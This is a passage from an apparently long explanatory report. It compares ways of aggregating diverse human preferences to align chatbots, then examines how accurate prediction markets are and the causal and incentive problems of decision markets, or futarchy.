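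The estimates are exact in the town but usually too high. For the 23 voters in the cyclic example, the values of u are 8/23, 11/23 and 10/23, which add up to 29/23. Kim and colleagues prove that each answer gets at least its true share of first choices divided by this total, so here each gets at least 79% of its share. The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. With M options, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

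A second guarantee is that a group making up a share w of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. For the forty, that limit is 70%. Neither group in the town could gain anything by lying, whereas 21 insincere voters can change the winner under the Borda count.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often people would prefer its choice to a film picked at random:

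| Method | Preferred to a random film | Smallest fraction of its fair share that any group received |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 78% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77% | 0 |
| Population-proportional alignment | 60% | 49% |

Serving groups proportionally greatly lowers a model's win rate, though a method that deliberately serves minorities will always look worse on a test that rewards majority support. In a language-model test with ten simulated questions about colours, the proportional model's answers beat the starting model's in only 62% of comparisons, against 86% for direct preference optimisation, a variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model. The proportional model gave the worst-served group 9% of its share, while direct preference optimisation gave it almost nothing. In two tests with more realistic prompts, the differences were small, and GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences in place of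 people.

Developers can also give different people different answers. Chatbots with user accounts have some information about their users, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses it to extend Nash learning. The method keeps a separate policy for each group that developers name in advance, such as older users or experts. Someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' policies, and each comparison that person makes updates all of those policies. With enough data, the bound that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population then holds for every group at once.

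The researchers tested this on data from a public tasting in which 3,369 people had rated four coffees. They trained the method on one simulated comparison from each person in the training data and measured welfare using other people's ratings. On average, the worst-served group had a distortion (lower is better) of 1.08 with separate policies and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everybody. Handing out the four coffees at random gave that group 1.12, which was better than the single learned policy. The researchers had chosen the groups after looking at a tenth of the data, and gains may be smaller for groups chosen without looking at any data first.

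### Voting on written principles

People can also vote on the rules a chatbot should follow, before any training begins. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write the principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

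Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and in this case it found two. To find common ground, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, so a statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.36, while one with 90% in one group and 20% in the other scores only 0.18. The organisers merged similar statements, rewrote the most widely supported ones as principles, and trained one model on them and another on Anthropic's own list. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more weight on impartiality and accessibility. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

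OpenAI took a different approach in *Collective alignment* (2025), asking more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible answers to contested questions and comparing their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two mostly agreed. Where they didn't, OpenAI kept the final say, revising some passages and declining or postponing other changes.

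Neither exercise has a mathematical guarantee like the bound for Nash learning. Their advantage is that anyone can read the principles and object to them, which nobody can do with the parameters of a reward model. But Halpern and colleagues point out that even after a vote on principles, someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. For example, nearly everyone can support both honesty and kindness and still disagree about what to tell someone who writes bad poetry.

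### Objections and replies

A lottery can look arbitrary because two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers, for no reason that either can discover. Defenders reply that chatbots already vary their answers, and that a maximal lottery uses chance only when no answer beats all the others. When majorities form a cycle, any fixed choice is also arbitrary, though less visibly so. This reply is convincing for a question about colours but much less so for medical advice, where people expect the same symptoms to get the same answer.

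Proportional methods can produce answers that most people reject. If a tenth of labellers think that vaccines cause autism, a strictly proportional chatbot would tell a tenth of its users that they do. Kim and colleagues partly remedy this with a setting that shifts probability towards answers with a higher u. At a setting of 10, the pool's share rises from 60% to 92%. They also prove that no method can both give every group a share and always choose the Condorcet winner, so developers have to decide how much of each they want. A better defence is to restrict proportional methods to questions of taste and value and settle factual questions by evidence, although somebody then has to decide which questions are factual.

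Defining the groups raises a similar problem. Population-proportional alignment defines a group as the people who share a favourite answer, so it needs no personal data, but it ignores how they rank the other answers. Training a separate policy for each group requires a list of groups, and whoever writes the list decides whose disadvantage counts. Small groups also require larger samples, because the error for a group depends on how many of its members give comparisons. If a group makes up 1% of users, the total sample must be 100 times as large as the one needed for the same accuracy across the whole population.

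The most serious objection is that many decisions can't be shared out, such as what to build on the town's one site. A lottery with a 40% chance of a library is fair beforehand, but if the pool wins in case X, the forty still get nothing from it. Sharing works when choices recur, as they do for a council with ten sites or a chatbot that answers millions of questions.

Some answers do harm even if a chatbot gives them only occasionally. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time because a tenth of labellers wanted it to help. Someone who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting the answer at least once. A single firm rule is safer for such requests. The cautious ranking from distributional preference learning also suits them better than choosing answers at random, because it records the disagreement among labellers without varying the chatbot's answers to match.

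### What experiment would settle it

Most existing tests count majority wins, which favours Nash learning, or shares of first choices, which favours proportional methods. The coffee study measures welfare more directly, using ratings that were not used by the learning methods, but its main comparison is with Nash learning, not a reward model.

A fair test would start with one language model and one set of comparisons from a representative sample of users. Developers would use these to train a chatbot with each of four methods (a single reward model, Nash learning, a proportional method and separate policies for groups), all with the same limit on drift from the original model. They would then randomly assign new users to the chatbots, without telling them which they had, and let them ask their own questions for some weeks. Users would rate how well each answer served them, and researchers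 would compare the chatbots' average ratings overall and in the worst-served group, using groups named beforehand. Comparing average ratings assumes that one person's point equals another's, so it would help to record outcomes too, such as whether users solved the problem they came with.

The test should include one more chatbot, trained on a single reward model fitted to ratings instead of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to ratings by least squares recovers average utility, given enough data, even when people disagree. If that chatbot did as well as the others, the problem would be asking people only which answer they prefer, and developers could keep the single score. If it raised the average but still failed the worst-served group, the case for keeping disagreement in the model would be much stronger.

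## How accurate market prices are, and how market-made decisions have gone

Hanson would let market prices decide policy because he thinks speculative markets gather information better than any other general institution. Enough prediction markets have now resolved for researchers to test part of that claim. Forecasts of events such as elections are easier to test than decisions, because they can be checked against the result. Testing a decision requires knowing what would have happened under the alternative, such as how a town would have fared with a building it chose not to build, and no one can observe that.

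### Calibration and the Brier score

A single forecast is hard to judge. If a contract trades at 70 cents and the event doesn't happen, the traders may have been wrong or just unlucky. Researchers therefore group forecasts of similar probability and check how often the events in each group happened. The forecasts are well calibrated if events given about a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the match is equally close at every other probability.

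Good calibration can mean very little, as Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, points out. In a sport without draws, half of all teams win, so someone who gives every team a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated and has told us nothing. The Brier score exposes this kind of forecaster. It is the average squared gap between forecast and result:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

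Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In Ohio's November 2026 Senate race, for example, Sherrod Brown's chance of winning stood at 70.3% on Kalshi two days before the vote, according to WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026). In the preceding weeks, it never rose above 57% in the model of Decision Desk HQ, an election data company. Brown won, so the Kalshi price scores 0.297², or 0.088, and a forecast of 57% scores 0.43², or 0.185. If he had lost, the scores would have been 0.494 and 0.325. A more confident forecast scores better when it is right and worse when it is wrong, so one race can't show which forecaster was better.

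Over many forecasts, the Brier score splits into three parts. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability p_k on n_k occasions out of N, and the event happens in a share o_k of them. If ō is the share of all the events that happen, then

Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. The third depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them. The table applies the formula to three people who forecast a long series of matches in which the home team wins half the time.

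| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gives 90% or 10%, and is right 90% of the time | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Gives 100% or 0%, and is right 99% of the time | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.01 |

The last forecaster has the worst calibration but is by far the most useful. A town choosing a building needs resolution too. Traders who priced every plan at the average satisfaction with past buildings could be well calibrated, but their prices would give the council no reason to prefer one plan over another.

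### A million resolved questions

In October 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky, Peer, Ben-Shachar and Gilead published a study of calibration in *PNAS*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the study covered 1,014,122 forecasts over ten years in twelve subject areas, made between a few hours and several years ahead. The forecasts came from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold, where people bet play money, and Metaculus, where they state probabilities without betting.

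According to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time overall. Calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life. NEWSru.co.il reports that forecasts improved as the event approached mainly because participants got better at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, which is resolution in the formula.

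The errors were larger on some subjects that matter to governments. Participants overestimated the chances of events in war, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. According to *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, Globes' interview with Michael Gilead, the psychologist who led the study, security events priced at 75% happened only about 63% of the time. Participants were better at forecasting war than peace. Gilead suspects this is because they wanted peace and let the wish affect their judgement, even with money at stake.

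About 80% of the questions concerned sport or economics, so the overall result is weaker evidence about the decisions Hanson has in mind. A twelve-point error would do no harm if it raised the price of every option equally. But if traders overprice the outcomes they hope for, a decision market will tend to approve proposals that promise those outcomes, such as a peace plan that is unlikely to hold.

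An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract has more cautious wording and adds that the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events. The sample includes a platform without betting, so the study doesn't show that money alone explains the good calibration.

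In a blog post, Decker tested whether more money makes prediction markets more accurate. He found no general tendency for markets with more money to be more accurate, but people may bet most on the questions that are hardest to forecast. He therefore used Polymarket's records of each account's trades to study what people do with their winnings. People who win a bet put much of the money into the kinds of market they already used, and whether they win is largely luck once the odds are taken into account, so some markets receive extra money for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. Decker found that this money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run, though he notes that traders might still do more research if they expected a market to be large. He also reports that market prices were more accurate than the other forecasts he compared them with, except sports betting odds.

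### The 2026 midterm elections

Prediction markets received several competing scores for the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026. WGCU's *Prediction markets gambled on political bets for the general election* (2026) gives the two main platforms' own figures. The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors* gives figures from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a non-profit research group.

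| Who did the counting | Markets | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Its own | 97%, including governors | 98.6% |
| Kalshi | Its own | 97%, including governors | 96.6% |
| Anti-Corruption Data Collective | Kalshi, Polymarket and Polymarket US combined | 91% | 95% |

Each of these bodies has an interest in whether market prices are judged accurate. The platforms attract more business if people trust their prices. The Collective argues in its report that election betting endangers elections and enriches a few accounts, and its case is stronger if the markets forecast poorly. It found that an equally weighted average of six forecasting models did about as well as the markets.

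The scores differ partly because the favourite can vary between exchanges and change from hour to hour. WGCU lists two races that both platforms got wrong, the Senate race in South Carolina and the governor's race in Texas. Jaime (2026), in *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?*, adds Iowa's Senate race, which the Republican lost after standing at 59% on Polymarket's American exchange.

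All these percentages measure how often the favourite won, so a win by a 51% favourite counts as much as a win by a 99% favourite. Most House seats are also safe for one party. Kalshi's favourites three months before the election lost in 25 House races. If Kalshi had a market for each of the 435 seats, 94% of its favourites at that point went on to win, barely below the share for its favourites on the eve of the vote.

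In its post-election analysis, Kalshi used Brier scores, which are more informative, and concluded that its prices substantially outperformed most forecasting models. It also claimed that its prices were 75% more accurate than poll-based models in close races, as of 9 a.m. on Election Day. According to WGCU, a New York Times review found that markets did better near Election Day but were no more accurate than polls for most of the season. Early accuracy matters for a council that must choose a building two years before the satisfaction survey.

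Models and markets are not fully independent, because Decision Desk HQ uses market prices as one input to its model, and traders can read the models before they bet. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't prove that traders contributed nothing, but it weakens the case for paying for a market where good models already exist. A market might add more on questions with few or no models, such as residents' satisfaction with a swimming pool, provided that enough people traded.

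The midterms are also a smaller test than the number of races suggests. Jaime lists Polymarket prices for eight Senate races that Democrats won. Together, the prices implied about five Democratic wins, and their Brier score was 0.17. If the races had been independent, the prices would have implied a less than 2% chance of Democrats winning all eight. But a national swing helped Democrats everywhere, so the results are closer to one surprise than to eight separate ones.

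### Markets against polls of forecasters

Election studies compare markets with opinion polls, which ask people how they intend to vote. A closer comparison is with prediction polls, which ask people for the probability of an event, let them update it whenever they like and reward accuracy. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes experiments that randomly assigned forecasters to prediction polls or markets, so the results can't be explained by better forecasters choosing one of them. When the best formulas were used to combine their forecasts, the best polls were often at least as accurate as the markets. Picking the best of several polls and formulas makes polling look somewhat better than it is, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the view that markets are clearly superior.

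Polls can also be well calibrated. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* grouped a crowd's probabilities in steps of five percentage points and found that the miscalibration part of its Brier score was 0.0015. That corresponds to a typical gap of about four points between the forecast probability and how often the events happened.

Scientists have run similar comparisons on whether published findings would replicate, meaning that repeating the experiment would give the same result. *Predicting replicability* combines four projects covering 103 findings in total. Market prices were on the right side of 50% for 75 findings (73%), and average survey answers for 68 (66%). This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The markets' predictions of failure were right much more often than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings that traders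 expected to fail, 28 did, but only 47 of the other 72 replicated.

*Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* gives markets less support. Its market opened at prices based only on each original study's p-value, a measure of how surprising the study's data would be if there were no effect. Those opening prices classified 76% of the claims correctly, compared with 69% for the final prices and 72% for the survey averages. The margins of error on a related measure of accuracy overlap widely, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but there was no sign that it improved them.

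Prediction markets have had mixed results in forecasting the economy, which bears on Hanson's suggestion that central banks would be good early users. *Can prediction markets predict?* summarises a study by Diercks, Katz and Wright of forecasts on Kalshi. Before Federal Reserve decisions, Kalshi's forecasts were more accurate than those implied by interest-rate futures and about as accurate as a survey of professional forecasters. Kalshi did slightly better than the consensus of economists on headline inflation, but worse on unemployment and core inflation (which leaves out food and energy). Its clearest advantage was that its forecasts changed daily, while the professional survey appears once a quarter.

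Hanson's premise therefore holds up well when markets are compared with pundits, but poorly when they are compared with careful polling of people who have a reason to be accurate. A market still has practical advantages, because anyone can take part and no organiser has to decide whose opinion deserves more weight. But a council that could recruit twenty good forecasters might get equally good advice from them with less effort.

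### Letting token prices decide

Most working decision markets belong to decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). The members of a DAO own digital tokens, and a program on a blockchain controls the organisation's money. MetaDAO, a prominent example on the Solana blockchain, decides proposals by comparing two conditional prices of its token.

Suppose a DAO has a million tokens worth $5 each, and someone proposes paying a developer $250,000 for a new product. The program opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market. A trader who likes the proposal deposits $1,000 and receives 1,000 pass-dollars and 1,000 fail-dollars. She spends her pass-dollars on 200 pass-tokens at $5 each. If the proposal passes, her pass-tokens become ordinary tokens and her fail-dollars become worthless. If it fails, her pass-tokens become worthless and her fail-dollars turn back into her original $1,000.

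If traders expect the product to add $450,000 to the value of the DAO, the net gain is $200,000, or 20 cents a token. The pass price should then settle near $5.20 and the fail price near $5. When trading ends, the program compares the average prices over the trading period, so a last-minute jump has less effect. If the rule requires the pass price to be at least 3% higher, this proposal passes with a 4% lead, and the program can release the money without anyone's approval.

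Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, published in October 2026, reports that decision markets govern $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, an average of about $2.3 million each. Galaxy manages digital assets and invests in the industry, so it gains if the sector looks promising. A count directly from the DAOs' public accounts would be better evidence. Even an exact total would not show how many proposals the markets have decided or whether the decisions were good.

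### Choosing research by market

*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* reports forecasts for 41 experiments. Researchers used the market to choose which experiments to repeat, and 26 have results. Replication is a clearer measure than a token price, because a repeat either produced a statistically significant effect or didn't.

The researchers also surveyed forecasters, and the average answers had a correlation of 0.90 with the market prices, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a survey would have put the experiments in much the same order. The survey answers had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual results, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 0.69. People clearly knew something about which experiments would replicate, and they could express it without a market. The other 15 experiments have forecasts but no results, so nobody knows whether the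 traders were right about them.

*AI Safety Research Futarchy* applies the idea to choosing research projects for MARS, a mentoring programme in AI safety. This is harder than picking experiments to repeat. A project can be valuable because it rules out a promising idea, or because someone builds on it five years later, and any measure used to pay traders within a few months will miss much of that value. The organisers of such a market also see results only from the projects they fund, so they can't tell whether the rejected ones would have gone better.

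### Why this record can't settle the argument

The same gap affects every proposal a DAO accepts or rejects. If its token rises from $5 to $6 after a proposal passes, the proposal may have helped, or all digital tokens may have risen that month. The fail market doesn't supply the missing comparison, because its closing price is a forecast that nobody can check. A separate difficulty is whether a conditional price estimates a decision's effect at all.

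Comparing DAOs that use markets with DAOs that vote wouldn't solve the problem. Founders who adopt an unusual way of making decisions probably differ from other founders in ambition, skill and the kind of investor they attract. A difference in performance could come from any of these.

Token price, the usual measure of success, also favours markets. Traders try to forecast that price, while voters may want the organisation to keep its prices low for users or to honour a promise to former staff. A DAO that chose by market could have a higher token price and still serve its members worse. A higher token price would be even weaker evidence that a town should decide by market, since residents can't sell their share in a library.

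Small decisions also attract few traders. The woman with 200 pass-tokens would gain $40 if the proposal passes and she is right about the 20 cents, which isn't enough to pay for a week of studying the developer's plans. Some election markets also have little trading. WGCU reports about $44 million of contracts on Kalshi for Florida's governor's race but less than $32,000 for one of the state's congressional races. Decker's finding that extra money doesn't improve accuracy in the short run offers little reassurance about such small markets, because it comes from markets that already had active traders. A good record for Kalshi or Polymarket on famous questions therefore doesn't show that a price set by three people is accurate.

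### A trial that could show a difference

A better test would choose at random between voting and markets across many similar decisions. Suppose a city builds hundreds of small neighbourhood projects and has two plans for each site. Residents vote first, and the city keeps the result sealed while traders bet on average satisfaction under each plan. If the vote and the market forecasts lead to the same choice, the city builds that plan. Otherwise, a coin toss decides whether the city follows the vote or the market. Two years later, an independent agency asks residents to rate the result from 0 to 10.

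Only the projects on which the methods disagree can show which is better, so the trial would have to be large. If average ratings typically vary by about two points from project to project, the city would need roughly 250 disagreements decided in favor of each method to have a good chance of detecting a half-point difference. If the methods disagree on a quarter of projects, the trial would need about 2,000 projects, or about 500 to detect a full-point difference. A large foundation or a group of cities could run a trial this large, but a town that chooses one building a decade could not.

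The city should also ask a panel of paid forecasters to estimate satisfaction for every plan, and include the panel's choice in the draw when the methods disagree. Otherwise, if the market's choices turn out best, that might only show that forecasts improve decisions, and a prediction poll could provide forecasts without any trading.

Satisfaction shouldn't be the only result that counts, because traders are paid to forecast it and voters may have had other aims. The agency could also describe both plans to residents who have lived with the finished building and ask which they would choose now. If markets led to higher ratings but residents more often wished they had the other plan, the council would learn that its measure was wrong.

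## Does a conditional price show what a decision would cause?

The price of pool contracts in a decision market reflects how satisfied traders expect residents to be if the town ends up building the pool. A council that follows the market treats that price as a forecast of the pool's effect on residents, but some of the satisfaction may come from the sound finances that let the town build it.

Statisticians write P(Y | X) for the chance of an outcome Y among the cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y if someone makes X happen. Rain is likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make rain more likely.

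*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) gives an example in which American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush and want to know which choice makes a North Korean nuclear attack less likely. A rebellion may overthrow Kim Jong-un. The example has seven equally likely states of the world, and in each the election result does not affect whether an attack happens.

| Kim Jong-un | Election winner | States with an attack | States without an attack |
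|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 1 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 1 | 1 |
| Loses power | Clinton | 0 | 1 |
| Loses power | Bush | 0 | 2 |

If Clinton were made to win in all seven states, two would end in an attack, and the same is true of Bush. Without intervention, Clinton wins in three states and Bush in four, and one state in each group ends in an attack. Traders who know the whole table therefore price an attack at 33 cents if Clinton wins and 25 cents if Bush wins. Voters who think those prices show each candidate's effect will elect Bush, even though electing him doesn't make an attack less likely. The prices differ because Kim's survival is a confounder, a common cause of the election result and the attack.

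Separate markets for the cases where Kim survives and where he doesn't would remove the error. The chance of an attack under Clinton is one half if he survives and zero if he doesn't. His chance of survival is 4/7, so the average is ½ × 4/7, or the correct 2/7. But ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and the exchange would cancel almost all of them. People would also have to agree on the list of confounders. A reader replied to Anders_H that far fewer quantities are enough when there are few causal links between the factors.

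The prices also depend on when trading ends. If it continues until after the rebellion has succeeded or failed, the two prices are equal, either both 50 cents or both zero. Anders_H's remedy is a binding promise to choose the president by the prices alone, so that nothing else can link the choice to the outcome.

### Two coins

In 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued that even a binding promise isn't enough. Suppose an exchange will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads, so A is the better choice by one percentage point.

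Now suppose that traders will learn what kind of coin B is before the market closes. If it always lands heads, its price will rise to $1, the exchange will flip it and the contracts will pay. If it always lands tails, its price will fall, the exchange will flip A and everyone who bought B will get a refund. Traders can therefore profit from buying B at any price below $1 without risking a loss, while a contract on A is still worth 60 cents.

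The size of the bias depends on how likely the news is. Let r be the chance that it arrives before the close. If B leads until then, the exchange flips B unless traders learn that it always lands tails, so the fair price of B is

0.59 / (1 − 0.41r)

At r = ½, B's price is 74 cents, and it exceeds A's once r is above about 4%. B is only slightly worse than A here, but at r = ½ traders would still pay more for B than for A if B had only a 43% chance of being the coin that always lands heads.

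Defenders of decision markets reply that a trader whose own purchase lifts B above A can't assume that somebody else has inspected the coin. A trader who does this by accident five minutes before the close, for example, should sell. They are right, and their reply is consistent with the formula, in which the excess over 59 cents disappears as r falls to zero. The bias comes from information that traders expect to arrive after they have bet.

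### Why no payout rule repairs it

Dynomight proves that an exchange cannot, in general, correct the price by changing what it pays traders. In the proof, the exchange may pay a trader any amount f(x, y, z), where x is what the trader paid, y is the final price and z is the outcome, except that it must return x if y is below a threshold.

Suppose two traders both think there is an even chance that the market will approve the pool, and both expect average satisfaction of 8 if it does. They disagree about what would happen if the pool were built after the market rejected it. One expects satisfaction of 2 and the other expects 7, so their overall estimates for the pool are 5 and 7.5. But their bets are refunded if the market rejects the pool, so every bet is worth the same to both of them whatever f is, and the prices they would pay can't show which estimate each holds.

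The proof assumes that there is a positive chance of cancellation and that the traders agree on how likely each final price and outcome is when the bets stand. Dynomight originally assumed agreement only on the average outcome, and corrected this after a reader pointed out that f might reward something other than the average. The theorem concerns what one price reveals about one option. It doesn't prove that a market with several options will choose the wrong one, and it doesn't apply if every option keeps some chance of selection whatever the prices are.

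### What traders did with the coins

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned the thought experiment into a real market. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* recounts that, under the rules, traders knew the odds for both coins and would learn the true nature of B 24 hours before the market closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from Manifold's newsletter, reports that traders soon pushed B to about 90%. Another user opened derivative markets to correct the gap, but it remained.

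Dynomight had predicted this and claimed victory, since everyone knew that A had the better chance and still paid far more for B. Dynomight also accepted that prices reflected the coins' real chances by the time the market closed, so proposed a harder version. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. A 1 closes the markets immediately and without warning, a 2 makes B's nature public, and any other number does nothing. The news and the close are equally likely to come first, so r is one half, and B should still be trading at about 74 cents if the markets close first.

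The newsletter compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a real danger that good design can contain. It points to three artificial features of the test: traders knew the exact odds, the news arrived before the close, and the market's prices determined which coin to flip. Exact odds are not essential, because the bias only requires traders to expect that others will learn more. The arrival of news matters most, and it is common in a market that stays open for weeks. Still, this was one play-money market on a problem designed to produce the bias, so it shows that traders notice the value of a refund but not how much that value distorts prices on a real policy.

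Manifold's traders also used a decision market to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors, which they won 4–3. The newsletter's doubt that this was a meaningful test is justified, because someone playing at random would win such a match half the time.

### Price, information, decision

Hanson calls the problem decision selection bias and dates his own discussion of it to a talk in October 1999. He agrees that both versions of the coin market give badly biased prices. In his account, the bias arises only when traders set a price, information then comes out, and someone decides after that. He therefore wants a prompt decision at an announced time.

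Hanson would also let people with the decision makers' information trade in the market. Suppose only the councillors know that the school beside the vacant site is about to close. If they choose the library, they reveal something about the site that outside traders hadn't priced in. Letting the councillors or their staff trade first would allow prices to reflect the closure before the decision.

When nobody knows the best time to decide, Hanson would hold a market before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In the coin example, deciding now gives at best a 60% chance of heads. If B's nature will certainly be revealed tomorrow, waiting gives 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%. Traders can then include the value of the coming news in the price of waiting, so they have no reason to include it in the price of B.

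These remedies suit a council that controls its own timetable, but they depend on insiders trading. A councillor who wants to keep the school closure quiet can choose not to trade.

Hanson and MetaDAO both compare prices averaged over a period, which protects against late price manipulation. But the early prices in that average are set before the arrival of information that can still change the decision. A longer averaging period therefore gives better protection against manipulation but leaves more room for decision selection bias.

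### The Bronze Bull

According to an argument published in January 2026, good timing is not enough, because traders' shared expectations can bias the market from within. In its example, someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The bull would do slightly more harm than good, but traders believe that a market would approve such an extravagance only if traders expected good times. They therefore associate approval with high welfare and rejection with low welfare.

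Suppose welfare is 10 in good times and 5 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the bull reduces it by 0.5. If traders expect the market to approve the bull 60% of the time in good times and 40% of the time in bad times, the prices are:

- approval: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 − 0.5 = 7.5
- rejection: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7

The market approves the bull, although it makes everyone worse off in both kinds of times. The market may also reject a bailout that would have helped, if traders take its approval as a sign of crisis and mark down the approval price. Economists call this kind of self-confirming belief a sunspot equilibrium.

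The argument assumes the 60% and 40% without deriving them from the way the market decides. Suppose that times are good and everyone knows it. Approval contracts trade at their correct value of 9.5, but rejection contracts trade at 5 because traders believe that only bad times lead to rejection. A trader can now buy rejection contracts until their price passes 9.5. The market then rejects the bull, times are still good, and every contract she bought pays 10. The claim that traders cannot exploit such a belief is therefore too strong.

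She needs enough money to change the decision, and she needs to know that times are good. If her money runs out at 8, the market approves the bull and she gets only a refund, like the bookkeeper who knew that the pool's builder was sound. If the knowledge that times are good is scattered among many traders and reaches the prices only in the last few trades, everyone who traded earlier does learn something new from the approval. Hanson's sequence then happens in the final minutes of trading, and announcing the decision time won't prevent it. The Bronze Bull is therefore a believable failure in a market that is thin or has scattered information, but the argument doesn't show that every decision market will fail this way.

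The risk that a conditional price will mislead also depends on the welfare measure. A statue affects national income far less than a recession does, so even a weak association between building the statue and good times can outweigh the statue's own effect. Satisfaction with one particular building depends much less on the state of the economy. This favours the narrower measures that Hanson suggests for projects such as stadiums.

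### Giving every option a chance

Refunds can also let traders profit by steering the decision. In an example from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011), a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she only corrects A's price, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A and she profits from her correction. The false bet against B costs her nothing because the exchange cancels it, which is why *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* calls such manipulation costless after the fact.

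Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no ordinary scoring rule (a formula that pays forecasters for accuracy) can prevent this when the decision maker picks the option with the best forecast. They found that a single expert can be led to reveal the best option, but the result doesn't extend to a market where many people forecast in turn.

Chen and colleagues extended the impossibility to every rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. If the car park has no chance, two experts who disagree only about the car park expect the same payment from any given report, so no formula can give both of them a strict reason to be honest about it. The reasoning in Dynomight's theorem is similar.

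If every option has some chance, honest incentives become possible. Chen and colleagues use what they call a decision scoring rule, which takes account of how likely the chosen option was. If the town picks an option that had probability d, it pays each forecaster

(1/d) × (score of the new forecast − score of the previous forecast)

An option with a 5% chance of being chosen pays 20 times the usual amount, and one with a 90% chance pays 1.11 times. Averaged over the lottery, the chance and the multiplier cancel out, so a forecaster expects the same reward as from a separate prediction market on every option and gains nothing by changing which option wins.

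The same scaling corrects the price of coin B. Suppose the exchange flips the higher-priced coin 95% of the time and the other coin 5% of the time, and traders learn B's nature before the close. Someone who buys B at price p expects to gain

0.59 × 0.95 × (1 − p)/0.95 − 0.41 × 0.05 × p/0.05 = 0.59 − p

and the price settles at 59 cents. Without the multiplier, the same lottery would leave it at about 96 cents, so a little randomness without scaled payments achieves almost nothing.

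The theorem assumes that traders care about expected profit, have no other stake in the decision and consider one forecast at a time. A trader could still mislead others early and profit from their mistakes later.

*Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a use for this design in a project funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The project needed confidence scores for about 3,000 social science papers, but researchers could repeat only about 100 studies with new experiments and check about 150 against other existing data. A simple rule would give each study a 5% chance of selection and multiply payments by 20. The design suits science because repeating a randomly chosen study is still useful. But in the first round of markets, 218 active traders made only 1,729 trades on 300 claims, or fewer than six per claim.

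### What the lottery costs

Randomising the decision is a bigger drawback for a town. If the town builds the market's favourite with 90% probability and each of the other plans with 5%, expected welfare in case X falls from 940 points to 888. The average loss is modest, but there is a one-in-twenty chance of building a car park that every resident likes less than the library. A council that drew the car park would face great pressure to cancel the lottery, and traders who expected this would no longer have reason to price the car park honestly.

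Giving bad options a smaller chance makes the town less likely to pick them but raises the multiplier if it does. With the automated market maker described earlier and *b* set at 100, the sponsor of a yes-or-no forecast could lose at most $69. That limit rises to about $1,390 if the town picks an option that had a 5% chance, and to about $6,930 if the option had a 1% chance. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst loss has no limit if an option's chance can be arbitrarily close to zero.

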